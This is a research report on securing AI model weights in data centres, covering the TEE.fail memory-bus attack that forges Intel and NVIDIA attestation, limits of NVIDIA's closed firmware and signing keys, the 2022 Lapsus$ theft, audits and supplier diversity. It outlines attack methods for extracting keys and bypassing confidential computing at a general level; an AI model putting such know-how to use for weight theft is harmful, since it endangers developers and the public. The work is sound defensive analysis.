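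### Physical attacks and TEE.fail

Manufacturers of confidential computing hardware promise little protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Thiergart and colleagues list this as a gap. The gap matters at SL5 because OC5 attackers might bribe a technician or get into a building, and RAND's experts rated both as highly feasible for them.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that such an attack can be done with a device costing less than $1,000. The device, built largely from second-hand parts, observes the data passing between a server's CPU and its memory. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used it on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and extracted the secret keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. With those keys, they could sign false reports that an unprotected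 machine was protected. They also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on a current AMD processor.

The attack also defeated checks on NVIDIA's confidential computing, without compromising a GPU or its firmware. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. Two applications accepted it and ran with no hardware protection. The applications relied on the CPU's attestation to identify the machine, and the researchers could forge that attestation.

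This is strong evidence that a valid attestation report doesn't prove a machine is safe if a stranger has physical control of it. It is weaker evidence about a developer's own data centre, because the attack requires someone to install equipment inside the server and control its operating system. A guarded building, two-person rules and regular inspections would make that difficult, but a developer that rents servers depends on its provider for all of these protections.

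AMD and Intel don't plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside what SEV is meant to prevent. Intel (2025) takes the same position on its processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing CPUs, so the weakness will last as long as the current hardware does.

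NVIDIA excludes fewer attacks from its threat model. Gu and colleagues describe the model as covering attackers who tap the connection between CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's stored firmware or remove the GPU from the server. It leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to reach the memory inside. That memory sits in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to tap than the separate memory modules that a CPU uses. But the weights usually pass through the CPU's protected virtual machine on their way to the GPU, so their security is limited by the weaker protection of the CPU's memory.

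Developers can reduce the risk without new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check that a machine is in a secure location, or accept only specific CPUs they know are in one. A frontier developer knows which servers it uses, so it could easily do the same and refuse to send decryption keys to any other machine. A forged report from elsewhere would then be useless. This would not protect an approved server from someone with physical access to it. For that, the draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that detect tampering and can erase their secrets, and it requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores.

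### What the AI companies have committed to

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that match a model's capabilities to the protections it needs. RAND argues that these promises mean little to outsiders without a shared understanding of how much security particular measures provide, and it created its security levels to try to build that understanding.

The companies' public statements overlap with the proposals above. In May 2024 OpenAI called for confidential computing on AI accelerators, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached a GPU whose identity had been verified. This resembles the key release that attestation makes possible. OpenAI presented it as a goal for research and investment, not as a description of its own servers. The stricter protections that Anthropic introduced for its models in May 2025 included limits on outgoing traffic from the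 systems that hold its weights. The standard it was applying was not designed to stop state programmes directed specifically at the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels to describe the security that models with certain capabilities should have.

These statements are hard to compare because they commit companies to different things. A limit on outgoing traffic could be a setting in ordinary network equipment or a physical cap at 5% a year, and only the physical cap would still work if that equipment's firmware were compromised. A commitment to a RAND level is broader. Read literally, a promise to reach SL4 includes auditing the source code in every GPU and network card, which no developer can do without the manufacturers' help. A company could reasonably meet SL4's aims in other ways, but outsiders would then need to know which measures it had replaced and with what.

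Contributors to the draft SL5 standard include the chief information security officer of OpenAI, the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic and a former holder of the post at Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed as a contributor does not mean a person endorses everything in the document and does not commit their employer to anything.

Developers can adopt some of these defences much sooner than others. With existing equipment, they can tighten update deadlines, isolate BMCs, keep a list of approved machines and restrict outgoing data. Accelerators that protect the weights without relying on the CPU require new chip designs. A developer that waits until it has a model worth SL5 protection will have to run it on chips that manufacturers designed years earlier.

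## Whether closed firmware from a single vendor is an acceptable risk

A developer that builds its clusters from NVIDIA's GPUs, network cards and DPUs relies on one company for nearly all the firmware that reads, moves or guards its weights. The developer can't read most of that code or replace it with its own. Few developers can end this dependence soon, so the practical choice is how far to limit it. That choice depends on what they can check for themselves and on how NVIDIA's firmware or signing keys could fail.

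### What is closed and who holds the keys

NVIDIA publishes the source code for the part of its GPU driver that runs in the server's operating system kernel. It supports Blackwell and later GPUs only through this open version, and confidential mode also requires it. The rest of the driver remains closed, including the core of CUDA, the software that programs use to run calculations on a GPU. In *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone who appears to be an employee mentions no plans to publish more.

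The GPU's firmware is closed too. OSnews published the criticism that opening the driver changed less than it seemed to, because much of the closed code now runs in "gigantic" firmware on the GPU.

NVIDIA signs the firmware of all three kinds of device, but customers have some control over the network devices. On a BlueField DPU, NVIDIA signs the pre-installed firmware and software, and customers are responsible for the keys for any start-up files of their own. The check that uses those keys covers boot loaders and operating system files, according to NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot*.

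NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* explains how a customer can put its own public keys into the firmware file for a ConnectX network card and re-sign it. A card accepts the new file only if the firmware already running on it recognises the key. The manual's examples use firmware from 2017, and NVIDIA may not offer the option for the cards in current AI clusters. Where it works, it could stop someone who has stolen NVIDIA's key from installing their own firmware, although the customer is still signing code it can't read.

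| Component | Source code public | Who signs it | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel driver | Yes | The customer, if it compiles the driver itself | The code |
| CUDA and the rest of the driver | Mostly not | NVIDIA | Whether the files match NVIDIA's release |
| GPU firmware | No | NVIDIA | Whether its hashes match NVIDIA's list |
| ConnectX firmware | No | NVIDIA, or the customer on some cards | Whether its hashes match NVIDIA's list |
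| BlueField's first start-up code and network firmware | No | NVIDIA | Whether its hashes match NVIDIA's list |
| BlueField's operating system | Largely, since it is based on Linux | NVIDIA, or the customer | The open parts of the code |

### What attestation proves

NVIDIA correctly says that attestation proves a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. It also promises "independent confirmation" that systems are "operating as intended", but attestation can't provide that. A matching hash shows that the device loaded a particular file, but not whether the code in it has a bug or a hidden function. The day before NVIDIA disclosed the July 2026 flaws in its ConnectX cards, a card with the vulnerable firmware would presumably have passed the check.

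The confirmation isn't very independent of NVIDIA either. NVIDIA gives each GPU its identity key, certifies the key, signs the firmware and hosts the list of correct values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes an NVIDIA cloud service that compares the GPU's reported values with that list. A customer can make the comparison on its own server instead, but it still needs NVIDIA's list.

Within those limits, the check covers hardware settings, the VBIOS, the firmware that the driver loads, and some settings that change while the GPU runs, according to NVIDIA. The check doesn't directly cover the kernel driver, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on the company's forum. In confidential mode, the CPU's attestation can cover the driver as part of the protected virtual machine.

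Developers can make attestation more useful by keeping their own list of approved firmware. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows that anyone can query NVIDIA's published values for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network cards and switches. A developer could save these values, approve each new version itself and reject any that NVIDIA had not published to everyone. This would make it harder to give one victim a special version, but it would not help against a flaw in the version that every customer receives.

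### Arguments for accepting the dependence

NVIDIA knows its hardware better than any outside reviewer could, and it has a strong commercial reason not to sabotage it, because it sells worldwide and would lose a great deal if a customer found a backdoor. Its 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in backdoor would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in US technology. But NVIDIA has a weaker incentive to prevent ordinary bugs. Customers mostly choose GPUs for speed, price and availability, and if a firmware bug let someone steal a model, most of the harm would fall on the model's developer and the public.

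Signing also keeps out almost everyone except NVIDIA. NVIDIA says a ConnectX card with secure updates blocks direct writes to its stored firmware and rejects files that are meant for another model or listed as forbidden versions. The known firmware implants by state attackers went into devices that lacked comparable protection or had it badly configured. This is a good reason to prefer signed closed firmware to unsigned firmware of any kind, but signing doesn't stop attackers who find a bug in genuine firmware or obtain NVIDIA's key.

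A third argument is that there are few alternatives, and most of them are closed too. A developer that switched to AMD's accelerators would be trusting AMD's firmware instead. This explains why developers accept the risk, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. The largest developers also have some choice of vendor. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's.

The best argument for accepting the risk is that attackers have easier routes to the weights. Below SL4, an intruder who controls the host can copy them, so money spent on auditing GPU firmware is mostly wasted.

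### Arguments against it

Because so many AI clusters run the same firmware, a single flaw could expose all of them. A developer isn't directly harmed when its competitors are exposed, but an attacker who can use the same exploit against ten developers can justify spending far more to find it. Shared firmware also helps defenders, because one fix protects every customer that installs it, and NVIDIA can pay for more security work than a small manufacturer could.

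That reply works better for bugs than for stolen signing keys. An attacker can use a stolen key on any device that still accepts it. If a device has the key's fingerprint burned into its fuses, as BlueField does, the manufacturer can revoke the key only if it designed the chip to allow that.

Relying on one vendor is also a problem inside a single cluster. A thief who uses firmware usually needs to compromise both a GPU, to read the weights, and a network card, to send them out. If different companies made the two devices, the thief would need to subvert both companies. NVIDIA probably uses separate keys for its different products, so one stolen key might not work for both devices, but a government that coerced the company could get both keys.

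Governments put pressure on chip companies. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a US lawmaker's proposal to require AI chips to verify their location and to restrict when they can start. The proposal was public and aimed at smuggling, which is very different from a secret order to help steal a model. How much such an order would matter depends on where the developer is. The US government has more direct ways to obtain a model from a US company than subverting its GPUs. For a developer in France or China, US power over NVIDIA is a much more serious concern.

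Other governments would have to work through an employee or a factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Reading the firmware's source code would not reveal it.

### The 2022 theft from NVIDIA

In February 2022 Lapsus$, an extortion group whose known members included several teenagers, broke into NVIDIA's network. The group claimed that it had administrator access for a week and took a terabyte of data, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets*. It released about 20 gigabytes. The table separates what the public evidence supports from what the group only claimed.

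| Material | Evidence that the group took it |
|---|---|
| Employee credentials and some proprietary information | NVIDIA confirmed it |
| Two certificates for signing Windows software | NVIDIA reported it, and malware soon carried the signatures |
| Source code | The group released some |
| Chip schematics, firmware and internal tools | The group's claim |
| Documents on Falcon, the older family of GPU control processors | The group's claim |
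| Keys for signing GPU, network card or DPU firmware | None in public |

Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* includes NVIDIA's confirmation of the incident, and INCIBE's *NVIDIA suffers cybersecurity incident* (2022) includes the company's report that certificates were stolen. Digital Trends' *Hackers stole top secret GPU details then Nvidia hit back* quotes the hackers' claim to have "everything about falcon".

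One of the stolen NVIDIA certificates was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Both had expired, but they still worked because Windows made an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reports that within days researchers found remote-access trojans and password-stealing tools signed with them. Blocking the certificates might also stop some older, legitimate NVIDIA drivers from working, according to Tyson's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*.

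These certificates can't sign GPU firmware. Windows uses them to decide whether to trust a program, while a GPU checks its firmware against different keys. The group's demands suggest that it didn't have the firmware keys. It told NVIDIA to issue firmware that would remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its 30-series graphics cards. A group with the right key could have signed such firmware itself. The demand is only weak evidence, since the group also claimed to be selling a way around the limit.

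The theft shows that intruders with far fewer resources than a state could reach some of NVIDIA's signing material, and that old keys can remain dangerous for years after their owner stops using them, though it doesn't show that anyone can forge NVIDIA's firmware. NVIDIA may well keep its firmware keys in dedicated hardware that never releases them. Even then, an intruder might be able to get the hardware to sign a malicious file, so customers would also need to know who can request a signature and who has to approve it.

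### The dispute over the H20

China's government raised the opposite worry, that NVIDIA itself had added something harmful. In July 2025, after the United States lifted export restrictions on the H20, a data-centre GPU made for the Chinese market, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the chip had a backdoor (PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*). CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the agency demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor, which could supposedly disable the chip remotely. In the statement quoted earlier, David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, denied that NVIDIA's chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

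The agency doesn't appear to have published any technical evidence. It also had another reason to cast doubt on the H20, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. NVIDIA would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. Chinese engineers have had H20s to examine and good reason to publicise a backdoor, so the lack of a public finding is some evidence in NVIDIA's favour. It is weaker evidence than the lack of a tampered Supermicro board, because a hidden function in closed firmware is much harder to find than an extra chip.

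Even a real kill switch would not give anyone the weights, but the dispute matters here because neither side could settle it with the tools customers have. Attestation would succeed even if NVIDIA had put a backdoor in its own firmware.

NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted in 1993, as evidence that backdoors backfire. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, so it is good evidence for that claim, but it also shows that a government has asked for a backdoor. NVIDIA's statement lists "independent validation" as part of sound security. A published review by engineers with access to the source code would be much more convincing than a denial.

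### What outsiders can learn about a closed system

In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, first released in 2025, Gu and colleagues made the most thorough public attempt to examine NVIDIA's confidential mode from outside. They had an eight-GPU H100 server but no special access to NVIDIA's code. They modified the open kernel driver to record its messages to the GPU and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

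According to an NVIDIA talk, one of the GPU's security processors sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports, but the company's patents describe a different one doing this. The researchers concluded that the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the protected area. But they couldn't tell which one does the work, which shows how little outsiders can see.

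They identified six paths that data takes between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, and found weaknesses in several:

- **Commands to the GPU's main control processor.** The commands are encrypted, but an attacker on the host can change the unencrypted fields that track them. This might let the attacker reorder, repeat or drop commands.
- **Commands to the Secure Processor.** An attacker might be able to point this processor at a different list of commands, although a signature check may stop it from running them.
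- **Memory erasure.** An attacker can tamper with the signal that reports when the GPU has finished wiping memory.

None of these gives an attacker the weights directly. The most important gap concerns CUDA, which transfers user data such as model weights. The researchers rated the security of this path as unknown because the relevant software is closed, and they offered only "reasoned speculation" about how it works.

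The study is evidence for both sides. A skilled team found real weaknesses without the firmware's source code and reported them to NVIDIA, so closed firmware can still be examined. The team also found no way to take over the GPU. But much of the work was possible only because NVIDIA had open-sourced the kernel driver, and the researchers could say least about the parts that remained closed.

Keeping firmware source code secret slows down both attackers and reviewers, but it hinders reviewers more because they have to look for every bug, while an attacker needs only one usable bug. AI systems will probably help both, but only the manufacturer can give reviewers the source code.

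### Source review and public audits

A large customer could make an audit of the source code a condition of its purchase. RAND's SL4 calls for this kind of audit. The customer's engineers, or a firm it trusts, would typically read the code on the manufacturer's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

The reviewers need to compile the code themselves as well as read it, and check that the result's hash matches the one in a device's attestation report, since the manufacturer might ship something different. Britain ran into this problem with the Chinese company Huawei, which funded a centre where British specialists examined the code in its telecommunications equipment. The centre's oversight board reported in 2018 that it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the specialists couldn't reliably reproduce the software that Huawei shipped. The specialists also found many ordinary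 engineering flaws, which is a point in favour of such reviews.

A review for one customer helps only that customer. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, launched a public alternative, S.A.F.E. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that approved outside firms review a device's firmware and hardware, repeat the review as the product changes, and publish a report. The report confirms that a competent review took place and lists the findings, but S.A.F.E. doesn't set a pass mark, so each buyer decides whether the findings are acceptable.

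The group added a list of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026. Firmware must be protected against rollback and carry signatures designed to resist future quantum computers. A root of trust must measure the firmware and resist physical attacks that disturb or observe the chip. GPUs must meet further requirements for memory, and network cards must meet further requirements for networking. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewers record whether it is secure anyway.

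NVIDIA's network devices appear to miss at least one requirement. S.O.L.I.D. requires attestation over version 1.5 or later of SPDM, the standard protocol for attestation reports. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists version 1.1 for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 devices. Buyers therefore can't assume that current products comply, although an older protocol version isn't a vulnerability in itself.

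An article in Semiconductor Engineering predicts that these schemes will become the normal basis for purchasing, but it promotes a company that sells S.A.F.E. reviews. There appears to be no public figure for the cost of reviewing a GPU's firmware, though for NVIDIA it would surely be small next to the cost of developing a GPU. The bigger deterrents are probably the risk of exposing trade secrets and the delay to each release, so customers may have to insist on reviews.

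A public audit would help because someone other than NVIDIA would have read the code. But human reviewers and AI systems both miss bugs, so a developer should treat a clean report as only one layer of protection.

### Open roots of trust

Another option is to open only the most important part of the firmware. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is an open-source root of trust that manufacturers can build into their own chips. S.O.L.I.D. names it as the preferred choice. OpenTitan, which Google launched in 2019, is an open design that can also serve as a separate security chip.

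Anyone can inspect open root-of-trust designs such as Caliptra. MacDonald and colleagues found dozens of bugs in Caliptra and two similar projects. Closed roots of trust probably contain similar bugs that outsiders have no chance to report, so these findings are a weak argument against open code.

Caliptra also addresses the risk that a manufacturer's signing key is stolen or used under coercion, because its design lets the device's owner sign the firmware too. If the device requires both signatures, someone with only the manufacturer's key can't install firmware. But the owner then has to protect its own key and approve every update, which slows urgent fixes.

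An open root of trust doesn't protect against bugs in the firmware it checks. If NVIDIA built Caliptra into a GPU and kept the GSP's firmware closed, customers could verify how the GPU checks signatures, but not the code that manages its memory. An open root of trust also has to be designed into the chip, so it can't help with GPUs that developers already own.

### In-house chips

A company that designs its own accelerator, as Google does with its TPUs, can read and change all the firmware it writes. The draft SL5 standard recommends custom development for critical components where the supply chain risk is otherwise unacceptable. It also recommends that the developer keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain those components.

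Designing their own chip would cost far more than most developers can afford. They would need a chip design team, several years, and software to replace CUDA. They would still depend on outside companies to manufacture the chip and usually to supply parts of its design. A developer that rents TPUs from Google avoids NVIDIA's firmware but has to trust Google's, and Google is also a competitor.

In-house firmware isn't necessarily better written than a supplier's. One cloud company's own network card made stray writes to memory. In-house designs can also be stolen, as Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows. But a company that controls the code can start fixing a bug immediately instead of waiting for a supplier.

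### Mixed suppliers

Buying from several manufacturers can reduce or increase the risk, depending on how the devices are arranged. Suppose that an attacker has a 2% chance of defeating any one manufacturer's device and that the chances are independent. If data must pass through two manufacturers' devices and each encrypts it, the attacker has to defeat both, and the chance falls to 0.04%. If a developer instead loads the same weights onto accelerators from two manufacturers, the attacker needs to defeat only one, and the chance rises to almost 4%.

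The draft SL5 standard requires different suppliers for the encryption devices on links between facilities, but for other critical components it asks for diverse suppliers only "where feasible". Where the market limits choice, as it does for accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues ask for compensating measures but don't specify them. For components that an organisation can't replace, the government text on which the draft builds suggests measures such as closer auditing and restricted access to source code.

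This difference is reasonable, since a second type of accelerator would probably make theft easier. But a developer that can run its models on two kinds of chip can negotiate harder for source code and can move its work if someone steals one manufacturer's signing key. To limit the theft risk, it could keep its most valuable model on only one kind of chip at a time.

Mixing suppliers works better if the GPUs come from one company and the devices that control outgoing data come from another. A compromised GPU would then have to get the weights past equipment that doesn't share its firmware or signing keys. This is much cheaper than replacing the GPUs, because a cluster needs only a few of these devices at its boundary.

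### When acceptance is reasonable

At SL3, a developer can reasonably accept NVIDIA's closed firmware without an audit and concentrate on keeping intruders off the host. It should still install firmware updates promptly, isolate its BMCs, restrict what network cards can reach in host memory, and reject firmware that isn't on its own approved list. These measures require nothing from NVIDIA beyond the updates and values it already publishes.

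At SL4, a developer's decision to accept NVIDIA's closed firmware should depend on a review by someone other than NVIDIA. The reviewers would need to examine the firmware that enforces confidential mode and match it to the hashes the developer's GPUs report. The developer should also cap outgoing data with equipment that runs no NVIDIA firmware. If NVIDIA refuses a review, a strict cap may make the remaining risk tolerable for a while, but the developer should say publicly that it hasn't met the audit requirement and explain what it has done instead.

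At SL5, a developer has to assume that an attacker might obtain NVIDIA's signing key or influence the company itself, so NVIDIA's signature is not enough on its own. The developer would need firmware it can compile from reviewed source code, devices that require the developer's signature as well as NVIDIA's, and inspection for changes made during manufacturing. It would also need a boundary that holds even if every NVIDIA device inside it is compromised, with limiters in series from two other manufacturers. NVIDIA's current GPUs don't meet these conditions, so a developer that wants SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029 would have to start negotiating for them now.
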